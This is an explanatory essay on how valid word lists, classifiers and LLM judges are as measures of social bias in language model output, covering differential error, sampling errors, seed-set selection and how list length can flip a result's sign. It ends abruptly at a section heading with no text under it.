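# Validity of word-list and LLM-judge measures of bias in language models

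## What a bias score is and what would make it valid

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes replies to users' prompts. Developers and outside researchers want to know whether those replies treat groups of people differently, but nobody can read millions of them. So evaluators use instruments, which are fixed procedures that turn a text into a number. Three kinds are common. With a word list (or lexicon), the evaluator counts how often certain words occur. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score one property of a text, such as toxicity or sentiment. An LLM judge is a second large language model that the evaluator prompts to score the first model's output against written criteria.

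All of these produce a bias score, but that score may not measure bias. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test of intelligence, for example, measures intelligence, and much of the useful thinking about bias scores borrows from their work.

### One measurement from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot recommends women and men in different terms. The evaluator writes a prompt, "Write one sentence recommending Maria, who works in our laboratory", and a twin that has Daniel in place of Maria. Nothing else differs, so a systematic difference between the replies must come from the name. One pair proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The evaluator therefore uses many names and prompts, collects several replies to each, scores every reply, and computes:

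group difference = average score for group A − average score for group B

If the replies about women contain 6 words of praise for warmth per 100 words and the replies about men contain 4, the group difference is +2. Its sign shows which group is treated worse only if a higher score means worse treatment. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) give a general form of this comparison, in which a model meets "group fairness" when |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε for all groups G and G′, where M is an outcome measure and ε a small tolerance. They call the choice of M subjective and contextual, so the evaluator still has to make the hardest decision, which is what to measure.

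In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this design on OpenAI's own models. They took prompts from real chats, varied the user name available to the chatbot, and had a language model compare the paired replies. One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. An education reply to a woman and an engineering reply to a man looks like a stereotype, but chance will sometimes produce that pair, and sometimes the reverse. So they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. The resulting rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% over random English prompts, but above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the comparison, wrote stories. Changing "5" projects to "some" in the ECE prompt was enough to give both names the same spread of replies.

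A first name is only a stand-in for a group. An evaluator could instead state the user's gender or write the prompt in a dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that this choice can change the conclusion about bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 bias tests and found no reason given for the demographic terms in 71% of them, and no list of the terms in a fifth.

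### One sentence, three scores

Suppose the chatbot writes "Maria is warm, patient and always happy to help the engineers with their notes." For the twin prompt, it writes "Daniel is sharp, patient and always ready to challenge the engineers on their designs." These sentences and the classifier and judge scores below are made up, but real instruments return numbers of this kind.

| Instrument | What the number is | Maria | Daniel | Difference |
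|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list: warm, patient, kind, caring, helpful | Matches in a 14-word sentence | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Sentiment classifier | Probability that the text is positive | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| LLM judge | Gender stereotyping, from 0 to 4 | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The word list matches "warm" and "patient" for Maria but not "help", because the list has "helpful" instead. Counting these five words cannot show that Maria assists with notes while Daniel challenges designs. The sentiment classifier gives both sentences the same high score because both are full of praise. A judge with criteria about stereotyped roles can flag Maria's help with notes, but with different criteria or a different judge model, the score of 3 might have been a 1.

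All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but an evaluator who uses the sentiment classifier to measure stereotyping will report no bias. Sentiment is a common choice of measure, and 23 of the 90 tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed compared it between groups. They give the example of a sentence claiming that some group "likes partying", which has positive sentiment but may show low regard for the group. Flattering stereotypes (good at maths, caring) raise the sentiment score, and many stereotypes about food or dress have no emotional tone for a sentiment classifier to detect.

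### What "bias" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the word "bias" is ambiguous. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not tell which bias was being measured in 11% of the tests, or how a good model should behave in 22%.

The broadest sense of bias is unequal treatment of groups. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power, and they include both demeaning portrayals and discrimination. Stereotyping overlaps with unequal treatment but has to be measured separately, because a single text can be stereotyped without any comparison group, and a model that stereotyped all groups equally would have a group difference of zero. Political slant concerns how a model treats contested issues and viewpoints, and AI laboratories run their own evaluations of it.

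Statisticians also use "bias" to mean a systematic error in an instrument. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several such errors in models' yes-or-no verdicts, including effects of the answer word and its printed position. A judge that answers "yes" more often when that option comes first is biased in this sense, regardless of how it scores women and men.

An LLM judge can be biased in all these ways at once. For the purpose of measuring another model, what matters is whether the judge's biases distort the group difference. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write a measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. Doing the same for bias scores and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives:

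measured difference = true difference + (average error for A − average error for B)

A judge that scores every reply one point too harshly adds the same error to both averages, and the error cancels. A judge that is one point harsher only on replies about women moves the result by a full point, enough to create a difference, hide one or reverse its sign. This is differential error. Jacobs and Wallach have a nice everyday case: both sexes overstate their height on dating sites, but men do it more often and by more, so the profiles exaggerate the gap between men and women. (Equal treatment by the instrument does not always mean exact cancelling. An instrument that misses half of all stereotypes in both groups halves the difference, though it keeps the sign.)

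*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) acknowledges that its LLM judge may reproduce the stereotypes under study, and recommends treating the judge's scores as heuristic indicators. That is a sensible default, but the concern is about one term in the equation above, which an evaluator can test.

### Repeatable is not the same as right

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating a language model's bias this way. Van der Wal and colleagues separate the construct, here bias, from its operationalisation, the observable stand-in that researchers measure. An IQ test, for example, is an operationalisation of intelligence. Psychologists make progress on intelligence without an agreed definition, and van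 der Wal and colleagues think bias researchers can too, as long as they spell out their assumptions.

Jacobs and Wallach draw the same distinction from the study of unfair computer systems. They argue that many of the harms described in that literature result from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. For example, US health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used models that predicted future costs as a proxy for need. Patients with less access to care have lower costs for the same needs, so the selection would have been unfair even if the cost predictions were excellent. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

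Jacobs and Wallach use wording from earlier social science to pose two questions about any instrument: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" The first is about reliability, how far an instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement or changes details that should not matter. They describe a New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, which is hard to believe of someone with 26 years' experience. An evaluator can test the reliability of a bias score by running the judge twice on the same replies, rewording its instructions, or replacing the words in a list with their plurals.

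The second is about construct validity, which is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. A reliable score can still lack validity. A word list always gives the same count for the same text, but a list that counts "patient" as praise will also count the noun in letters about hospital work. If the chatbot describes women as nurses more often than men, this error inflates women's praise counts more and looks like a real difference in praise. Averaging over more letters does not fix this, because averaging reduces only random error. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a test made of copies of a single item would be perfectly consistent, so high consistency can even be a bad sign.

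### Evidence for validity

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity and stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Four of these aspects matter most for bias scores.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that gender bias might have at least two parts: stereotypes about each gender, and treating male as the default. The five-word list above covers a small part of the first and none of the second. A model could score low on it and still call every unnamed engineer "he".

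Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Van der Wal and colleagues cite several studies in which bias measures that should have captured the same thing did not correlate with one another. Even when two measures agree, the agreement is weak evidence if the validity of the comparison measure is in doubt. The Word Embedding Association Test, a well-known early measure, scores how close words lie to pleasant and unpleasant words in a model's numerical representation of vocabulary. Its inventors compared it with the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that infers people's associations from their behaviour in a sorting task, and found that associations that were stronger in people were also stronger in the model. But psychologists dispute the validity of the Implicit Association Test, and nobody knows how closely a model's biases ought to match human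 ones.

Jacobs and Wallach give the same warning about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with other scores that also treat arrests as if they were crimes, which would give a false sense of security. They define convergent validity strictly, requiring that the comparison measure already have established validity. Bias research has no gold standard, as van der Wal and colleagues say, so a bias score can rarely meet that definition, and most claims of convergence meet only a weaker one.

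Discriminant validity (van der Wal and colleagues call it divergent validity) means that a score does not correlate strongly with things it should not measure. The most serious confound is general ability. A small model that cannot follow a bias test's instructions will answer more or less at random, show no difference between groups, and look fair. Someone comparing models of several sizes could then conclude that bias grows with size when only competence does. Scores can also correlate just because they come from the same method, so psychologists use a multitrait-multimethod matrix to compare several constructs, each measured by several methods.

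Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts something relevant outside the test. If warmth words in recommendation letters matter, letters with more of them should change whom employers hire. Little evidence of this kind exists. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the Word Embedding Association Test does not seem to predict bias in the tasks people use word representations for. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed 90 tests, 61 of which looked only at general-purpose models, apart from any particular use. In 2023 the reviewers knew of no study that clearly linked such results to how the models behave when people use them to generate text.

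A correlation needs many test-takers. Psychologists can recruit hundreds of people, but hundreds of comparable language models are much harder to find. An evaluator can instead correlate two instruments across replies, which shows whether they rank texts alike but not whether they rank models alike. A measure that is valid for one group difference also may not be valid for another. In the OpenAI study, the language model's ratings tracked human ratings closely for gender stereotypes and less closely for racial ones.

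### Wrong sign, wrong size

A group difference also carries sampling error, because the evaluator sees only some of the replies that the model could have written. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe two errors that can result. A Type S error is a statistically significant result with the wrong sign, and a Type M error is a result of the wrong size, usually too large. Both come from selecting results by significance. A result normally counts as significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical chance variation in the estimate), so a noisy study of a small effect can reach significance only by overestimating the effect's size, sometimes with the wrong sign.

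To see how bad this could be, they assume a plausible true effect, based on outside knowledge rather than the study's own result, and work out what repeated studies of the same design would find. Their example is a survey in which very attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Judging by earlier research on birth ratios, even a 1-point difference would be implausibly large. Yet if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect eightfold on average. At 0.1 points, the figures are 46% and 77-fold. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, its significant results exaggerate that effect by about 12% on average and almost never have the wrong sign.

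Bias measurements can easily be too noisy for their significant results to be reliable. Suppose a chatbot stereotypes in 11% of replies about group A and 10% of replies about group B, and an evaluator samples 500 replies for each group. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a measured difference must be at least 3.8 points to be statistically significant, but the true difference is only 1 point. About 8% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would on average exaggerate the size of the difference by a factor of between four and five.

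Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, see only limited uses for these concepts. They prefer to test against the smallest effect that matters and to report the critical effect size, which is 3.8 points in the chatbot example. Gelman, replying to Lakens's blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), still recommends the calculations to others, though he seldom needs them himself because he seldom selects results by significance. Both positions give someone reading a bias result much the same warning, that a test with a threshold of 3.8 points is useless for finding a difference of 1 point.

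A larger sample fixes that problem but not differential error, which Gelman and Carlin's figures exclude by assuming an unbiased estimate. Suppose the true difference is −1 point and the judge's errors add 2 points to group A. The measured difference then averages +1 point. With 500 replies per group, that false difference would usually not be statistically significant. With 100,000 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.13 points, and the evaluator almost always gets a highly significant result with the wrong sign.

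## Choosing and checking the words in a list

The words on a list can alone cause larger errors for one group than for another. An evaluator can catch many of these errors by reading the list and a sample of its matches before calculating any group difference.

### How matches become a score

The simplest list score is a rate:

matches per 1,000 words = 1,000 × number of matches ÷ total number of words

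The division matters because a chatbot may write longer replies for one group. An evaluator who instead counts the replies with at least one match will give longer replies higher scores. If one word in a hundred is on the list, a 10-word reply has about a 10% chance of containing a match, and a 20-word reply has about an 18% chance.

Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, score how often a model finishes a sentence with a hurtful word. They wrote 15 templates such as "The woman dreams of being a ___" and varied the subject among 28 terms for people, half male and half female, which gives 420 prompts in each of six languages. The model supplies its K most probable completions for each prompt, and a program looks them up in HurtLex, a multilingual list that sorts hurtful words into categories such as derogatory words, animals and prostitution. The score is the share of completions with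 a match:

HONEST = [ Σ(t ∈ T) Σ(c ∈ C(t, K)) h(c) ] ÷ (|T| × K)

Here T is the set of prompts, C(t, K) is the set of K completions for prompt t, and h(c) is 1 if completion c contains a HurtLex word and 0 if not. With K = 20, the English model BERT-base scored 3.55%, which means that about 298 of its 8,400 completions contained a HurtLex word. The GPT-2 models averaged 6.2% and the BERT models 3.1%. Nozza and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that BERT models fill in one missing word, while GPT-2 models can write several, any of which can trigger a match.

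HONEST gives every match the same weight, whereas VADER, a sentiment tool, starts from a list that gives each word its own positive or negative value. VADER applies rules for context, such as negation, and returns a score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used VADER to score text that models wrote from 23,679 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia sentence about one of 43 groups. It classed a text as positive at 0.5 or above and negative at −0.5 or below.

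Dhamala and colleagues also compared VADER's labels with those of crowd workers on 1,960 texts. The labels matched for 81% of the texts, and they concluded that their automatic measures approximate human judgement well. That seems generous for VADER, because their figures imply that the workers labelled about 76% of these texts neutral, so labelling every text neutral would have matched the workers nearly as often. The workers agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels. One of BOLD's gender results depends on these negative labels, which VADER gave to 6.9% of the texts from prompts about male actors and 4.7% of those from prompts about actresses.

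### What evaluators use lists for now

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) included a safety evaluation that used VADER to score the sentiment of each BOLD prompt together with the model's continuation. Sentiment was more positive for actresses than for actors, more positive after the models were fine-tuned for chat, and mostly negative for fascism. The prompts came from Wikipedia and differed between groups, so some of each group difference came from the prompts rather than the model. The paper called such automatic measures "by no means fully comprehensive" and noted that most of the benchmarks predated chat models. *Code Llama* (2023) also reported BOLD scores for Meta's programming models.

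Several more recent papers use word lists for narrower purposes. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms to count gendered language in model outputs. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) uses nine categories of stereotyped words to compare messages that models wrote for men and for women. With GPT-4o, the odds of finding "agentic" words, which express assertiveness, were about four times as high in the messages for men (odds ratio 4.03).

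Some researchers use a list to measure training data instead of output. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, count words that refer to each group and compute how far the groups' shares are from equal:

DR = ½ × Σ |share of group g − 1/M|

M is the number of groups. In a sample of web text, news and Wikipedia, DR for gender was 0.216, so male words made up about 72% of the matches. In a copy of the data that other researchers had rewritten in gender-neutral language, DR fell to 0.145.

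Some larger systems that rely on language models also use lists. Görge and colleagues use theirs to pick out sentences that mention a group, and only those sentences go to a language model that looks for stereotypes. If someone insults women with a slur that is missing from the list, the model never receives the sentence. In *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), several LLM agents debate whether a news article is biased, and one agent's evidence includes matches from a list of politically loaded terms.

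Other studies use seed sets, which are short word lists that stand for a concept or group inside a model's numerical representation of language. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses 21 female and 21 male terms this way.

### Where the words come from

In *Bad Seeds*, the most thorough study of such lists, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and traced the words' origins where they could. Some of these papers drew on more than one source.

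| Source of the words | Papers (of 18) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 | Unintended words get in unless someone cleans the list |
| Earlier bias research | 7 | Words may have different meanings or frequencies in new texts |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | A respected origin can discourage researchers from checking |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The researchers' biases shape the list |
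| Dictionaries and sentiment lists | 3 | Earlier validation may not hold for new kinds of text |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes end up in the list |
| Government population data | 2 | The data are mostly American and the categories crude |

To see how much the choice matters, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained one set of word vectors on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and another on 136,000 reviews of history and biography. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. They then measured how close each of six published seed sets for "female" was to a set of unpleasant words.

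On the romance reviews, all six sets gave similar results. On the history and biography reviews, the results varied so widely that the scholar could find a large difference between the genres or no significant difference, depending on the set. Some disagreement was to be expected, because one of the six was a list of jobs stereotyped as female, including "nanny" and "baker". But a scholar who had tried only one set would have seen no sign of a problem, and the romance reviews alone would have suggested that the choice of set hardly mattered.

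Antoniak and Mimno group the causes of such instability into definitional, lexical and set factors.

Definitional factors concern what the words mean. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so any test of whether women are associated with domestic work was partly circular. A list for unpleasantness included "cancer", which may simply be a more common topic in texts about some groups. Crowd workers helped build a list for ugliness that included "fat" and "wrinkled", so the measure itself contained a stereotype. Definitions can also be too crude, as when a few first names represent a race.

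Lexical factors are properties of individual words, mainly frequency and part of speech. Earlier researchers showed that the Word Embedding Association Test needs paired seed words of similar frequency, and that someone could choose seed words to get the result they wanted. Names and pronouns can also measure different things in a model, sometimes age instead of gender.

Set factors are properties of the list as a whole: its size, its similarity to the list it is compared with, and how the words in the two lists are paired. Two sets of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the method barely separated them. Pairing matters when researchers subtract one vector from another ("man" from "woman", "he" from "she") and look for a direction that the differences share. Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant direction for the usual gender pairs,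 but not after they shuffled the pairs. With words for rich and poor, the shuffled pairs produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the intended pairs did. The pairing problem affects only vector methods, because plain word counts ignore pairing, but the definitional problems affect counts just as much.

In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues repeated the work with new code because the original code was not public. They confirmed that the seed sets for "female" gave inconsistent results and that shuffling could spoil the gender direction. They also checked the sources of the words in all 18 papers and agreed with the original table.

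Antoniak and Mimno reported that, in Wikipedia text, the more similar two seed sets were, the less of the variation a single direction could explain (a correlation of −0.67). Van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend in Wikipedia and *New York Times* text, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in both sets of book reviews. When they instead measured how far apart the method ranks the two sets, similar sets did worse on all four collections. The general warning about overlapping lists therefore stands, but an evaluator cannot assume that a list will behave the same way on different kinds of text.

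### Define the concept and remove words that name the group

The first check is to write down what a match is supposed to show, because that determines which words belong in the list. HurtLex has a category for homosexuality, so HONEST counts "he is gay" as a hurtful completion. Nozza and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are not necessarily hurtful, but argue that a model should not offer a sexual orientation as its first completion of a general-purpose sentence. That is reasonable, but it is a different construct from hurtfulness, and someone who reads the score as a rate of insults will misunderstand it.

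The evaluator should remove words that name the group from any list meant to measure how a text treats the group. If "mother" is on a list of caring words, texts about women will score higher than texts about men even when both describe their subjects the same way. A prompt that names the group can cause the same problem if it is scored along with the reply. Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ" before they scored the texts.

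A simple test for this problem is to remove the words and rerun the analysis. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) did this for its main estimate, which was −0.194 over 2,924 terms. Without the seed words and explicitly gendered terms, 2,882 terms remained and the estimate was still −0.194. Without the 5% most strongly gendered terms, it grew slightly in magnitude, to −0.227. Words that name a gender were therefore not producing the result.

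A list used to count mentions of a group should contain words that name the group and exclude words merely associated with it. Görge and colleagues require each word to refer to the group or its members, be correctly spelled and unambiguous, and have no stereotyped associations (so "nurse" cannot stand for women). They also exclude proper names and compounds such as "male developer", which a program could count twice.

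### Letting a language model draft the list

Görge and colleagues put these criteria into a prompt and had language models write the lists. For gender, they ran the prompt 15 times, asking for 300 words each time. Removing duplicates left 1,154 female and 1,358 male words from GPT-4.1, which covered about 80% of a much-cited published list. The words from Llama 3.3-70B covered just over half of it.

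The researchers rejected most of the drafted words. They dropped words that never occurred in their data, kept the most frequent pairs, and had a person check the remaining 324 pairs against the criteria, which only 142 met. The same check removed "monk" from the list for Buddhism and "European" from the list for Christianity. It also cut the published gender list from 222 pairs to 171, so the human-written list had many unsuitable words too.

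A language model can therefore save a lot of the work of thinking up candidate words, especially for attributes such as age, which have few published lists. Choosing among the candidates still takes judgement. After vetting, the list for middle age had only 19 words, compared with 83 for youth, because words like "parent" fit people of many ages.

Only one member of the research team vetted the words, which is a weakness because nobody knows how often a second person would have decided differently. People can disagree widely about bias. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work on labelling biased words in which agreement was 0.419 among experts and 0.144 among crowd workers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Deciding whether "widow" refers to a woman is easier than deciding whether a word is biased, but having a second person check the words would take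 little work.

### Read the matches in context

Besides vetting each word on its own, the evaluator needs to read a random sample of matches for each group, with the surrounding sentences, to see how the chatbot uses the words.

Double meanings are the most common problem to look for. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* puts "actor" and "hero" on the male side of its list, although English speakers also use both words for women. The matching rule can also produce false matches. Joshi and colleagues search for strings of letters rather than whole words, and note that this allows some matches inside other words. A search for "rant", for example, would also find "grant" and "warrant".

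They deal with ambiguity in two other ways that evaluators could copy. They score each term for how loaded it is, and "alleged", a normal word in legal reporting, scores too low to trigger a match. They also keep a list of 234 protected terms, such as "interest rate" and "vaccination", that the system must never treat as loaded.

Negation and quotation are harder to fix with a better list. "She is never careless" contains a word of criticism but is praise. In one of the toxic outputs in BOLD, a woman's memoirs describe a man as a "wicked, murderous jerk". A word list would count the insult against women because the prompt was about a woman, even though the insult is aimed at a man.

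These errors matter most when they are more common for one group. Suppose a list of critical words gets 6 matches per 1,000 words in replies about women and 5 in replies about men. The evaluator reads 100 matches from each group and finds that 60 of the women's and 90 of the men's are real criticism. The corrected rates are 3.6 and 4.5, and the sign of the group difference has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

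Reading matches cannot reveal what the list misses, so the evaluator should also read some texts with no matches. For Italian, for example, HurtLex includes the masculine insults "buffone", "cretino" and "zotico" (clown, moron and lout) but not the feminine forms "buffona", "cretina" and "zotica". Across all languages and models, derogatory words made up 12.3% of completions for male subjects and 9.2% for female ones, and Nozza and colleagues attribute this gap to the missing forms. They conclude that their results underestimate the real problem, which is right for the overall rate of hurtful completions, but the missing forms also make it unclear whether male subjects really receive more derogatory completions than female ones.

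The missing forms may not be the whole explanation. English insults rarely change with gender, yet the English BERT models produced derogatory words more often for male subjects (6.4%) than for female ones (2.8%).

### Check frequency and try a second list

A few common words often account for most of a list's matches, and many words never match at all. Joshi and colleagues searched a standard set of 4,121 news sentences for the 449 terms in their released file, and 336 of the terms never occurred. A few lines of code can produce a table of matches per word and per group. If a single word accounts for most of a group difference, the evaluator should report the difference as a finding about that word, or at least show the result without it.

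But frequency is a poor guide to a word's quality. When Görge and colleagues ranked candidate words for religions by frequency, ambiguous words such as "community" ranked near the top for Christianity, above clearer ones such as "protestant". For age and religion, they instead used the order in which the language model had produced the words. In studies with word vectors, researchers can also control for frequency statistically. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* did this, and the result was again −0.194.

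The next check is to repeat the measurement with another list for the same concept. Antoniak and Mimno recommend this because the usual significance test for seed sets only reshuffles the words already chosen, so it cannot show how other words would change the result. The second list should differ from the first as much as the concept allows. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* repeats its analysis with a list of family roles and pronouns and with a list of only first names. The list of names is a demanding test because it shares no words with the main list. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* extends its seed list from five pairs to ten, and its estimate moves only from −0.194 to −0.208. This small change is reassuring about the number of pairs, which can itself affect a result, but extending a list is a weaker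 check than using one that somebody else built.

If the terms in a list have weights, the weights need the same test. Joshi and colleagues assigned theirs themselves, without a second rater. When they reran the matching without weights on 1,173 sentences that contained at least one listed term, 90.7% of the selected evidence stayed the same. For this system, the choice of terms is therefore a better place to start looking for errors than the weights.

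### Publish the list that ran

Antoniak and Mimno had trouble finding the seed sets they wanted to study. Some were buried in program code, and some projects described their seeds differently in different places. In one case they could not find the full list.

The same thing can happen in a carefully documented project. The system that Joshi and colleagues built uses 793 terms when it runs, but their released word-list files contain only 449. Another 342 terms, 43% of the total, appear only in the program's source code, which is also public. The program adds these terms on every run, not just when the file fails to load. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the released files would have a much shorter list and could get different results. Joshi and colleagues describe the gap in detail in an appendix and plan to merge the two lists.

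The safest practice is to have the program save the final list when it runs, after all merging and filtering, and to publish that file. Other researchers need more than the words to repeat the measurement. Joshi and colleagues' system also depends on a list of 214 neutral phrases, a table of 58 emotional keywords and a minimum score for a match, all of which are in the code. Researchers would need these as well as the weights, the matching rule and the reason for including each group of words. For lists that consist largely of slurs, Antoniak and Mimno suggest adding a content warning or leaving the words out of the paper, as long as the full list is available elsewhere.

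## How the number of words changes the size and sign of a result

Vetting removes bad words from a list but does not settle how many good ones it should have. The 178 seed sets that Antoniak and Mimno collected vary greatly in length, and the longest has 1,460 words. Length matters because two evaluators can score the same replies with sensible lists for the same concept, one short and one long, and reach opposite conclusions about which group the chatbot favours. (Changing an LLM judge's settings can reverse a result too, but with a word list the evaluator can trace the reversal to particular words.)

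### The score as a sum over words

When an evaluator scores texts by counting matches, the group difference is a sum with one term per word:

group difference = Σ(w ∈ list) [ rate of w for group A − rate of w for group B ]

If the words have weights, the evaluator multiplies each term by its weight before adding. This works for counts and rates, but not for the share of replies with at least one match, because a second match in the same reply doesn't change that share.

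In this invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot's recommendation letters credit women with more warmth than men. They start with a list of four words and later add five more. The rates are uses per 10,000 words.

| Word | Women | Men | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caring | 9 | 5 | +4 | +4 |
| kind | 7 | 6 | +1 | +5 |
| helpful | 6 | 8 | −2 | +3 |
| supportive | 5 | 4 | +1 | +4 |
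| friendly | 4 | 6 | −2 | +2 |
| loyal | 3 | 6 | −3 | −1 |
| generous | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| considerate | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| patient | 4 | 12 | −8 | −10 |

The first four words give +4, so the letters seem to describe women as warmer. All nine give −10, so the same letters seem to describe men as warmer. Most of the −10 comes from "patient", which is often a noun in letters about doctors. Without it the result is −2, which is still negative because "friendly", "loyal" and "generous" are also used more for men.

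In the short list, "caring" contributes +4 and the other three words cancel out, so the result is a finding about "caring" alone. Frequent words tend to determine these sums because their rates can differ by more. A word that appears once per 10,000 words can hardly produce a difference of 4.

An evaluator can reduce the influence of frequent words by averaging the logarithm of each word's ratio, log(rate for women ÷ rate for men), instead of adding differences. This does not help much in this example, because the average still changes sign, from +0.17 for the first four words to −0.20 for all nine and −0.09 without "patient". Log ratios also give rare words too much influence, because a word used twice for women and once for men counts as much as a word used 200 times for women and 100 times for men.

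### One word that made a country look angry

A study of September 11, 2001 shows how much a single word can distort a result. The psychologists Back, Küfner and Egloff used LIWC, a program that counts words from ready-made lists, to analyse messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers that day. *Emotions in pagers after 9/11* quotes their conclusion that people "steadily became angrier".

Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 of the messages for the words on the anger list and found 16,624 matches. Of these, 5,974 (36%) were in nearly identical messages sent to one pager. Each was an instruction to reboot a computer and ended with the label "CRITICAL" and the time. "Critical" is on the anger list, presumably because it can mean disparaging, but in these messages it meant urgent.

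The reboot message first appeared at 11:42 a.m. and by mid-afternoon was going out about 552 times an hour. People were also sending fewer messages, so its share of the total kept rising. With the reboot messages included, the correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message was 0.84. Without them, it was 0.20. Anger words were still about twice as common after the first attack as before it (0.039 per message against 0.019), so the list did detect a real change, but their frequency rose very little after that. According to Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, the original researchers accepted that the reboot messages had distorted their result for anger, but said their results for sadness and anxiety were unaffected.

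Chatbots also repeat themselves. If a list of negative words includes "sorry" and the chatbot starts every refusal with "I'm sorry", each refusal adds a match. A chatbot that refuses one group's requests more often will then appear to use a more negative tone with that group. The difference in refusals may be a serious problem, but it is a separate problem from tone.

### Treating the words as a sample

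Evaluators usually calculate how much a result might have changed if the chatbot had written other replies, but less often consider the effect of choosing other words for the measure.

Suppose there is a large pool of words that could reasonably stand for warmth. Across the pool, the per-word differences have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average word leans slightly towards women but many individual words lean towards men. If an evaluator draws n words at random, the total has a mean of 0.2n and a standard deviation of √n. The chance that it has the wrong sign is roughly:

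P(wrong sign) = Φ(−0.2 × √n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Words on the list | Chance of the wrong sign | Chance that two such lists disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 45% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 25 | 16% | 27% |
| 100 | 2% | 4% |

These figures assume that the evaluator knows each word's difference exactly. They describe the uncertainty that remains after collecting an unlimited number of replies.

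The same reasoning applies to the warmth example, where the nine per-word differences have a standard deviation of 3.3. The standard error of their total is 3.3 × √9, or about 10, so the result of −10 is only one standard error from zero. The four-word result is +4 with a standard error of 4.9, and the eight-word result is −2 with a standard error of 6.4. None of these results is distinguishable from zero as a claim about warmth in general, so the change in sign is unsurprising.

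In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called ignoring this uncertainty the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Psychologists would test people on a set of words and allow for chance in the choice of people but not of words. They then drew conclusions about language in general, though their statistics supported conclusions only about the words they had used. Clark argued that the analysis should treat the words as a sample too.

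*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) makes a related criticism of two measures based on word vectors, including the Word Embedding Association Test. Both average over words before the statistical analysis, which hides how much the words differ from one another. The paper's proposed alternative produces fairly wide intervals, and the average differences it finds between stereotyped and neutral words are not very large.

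Treating the words as fixed is sometimes right. If a company has banned 40 slurs and wants to know how often its chatbot uses them, only those 40 words matter. "Warmth" has no such complete list, but nobody draws warmth words at random either, so the table above is only a rough guide. People probably think of the most stereotyped words first. If so, a short list would tend to exaggerate a difference, and adding words would reduce it.

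### Why a longer list can be worse

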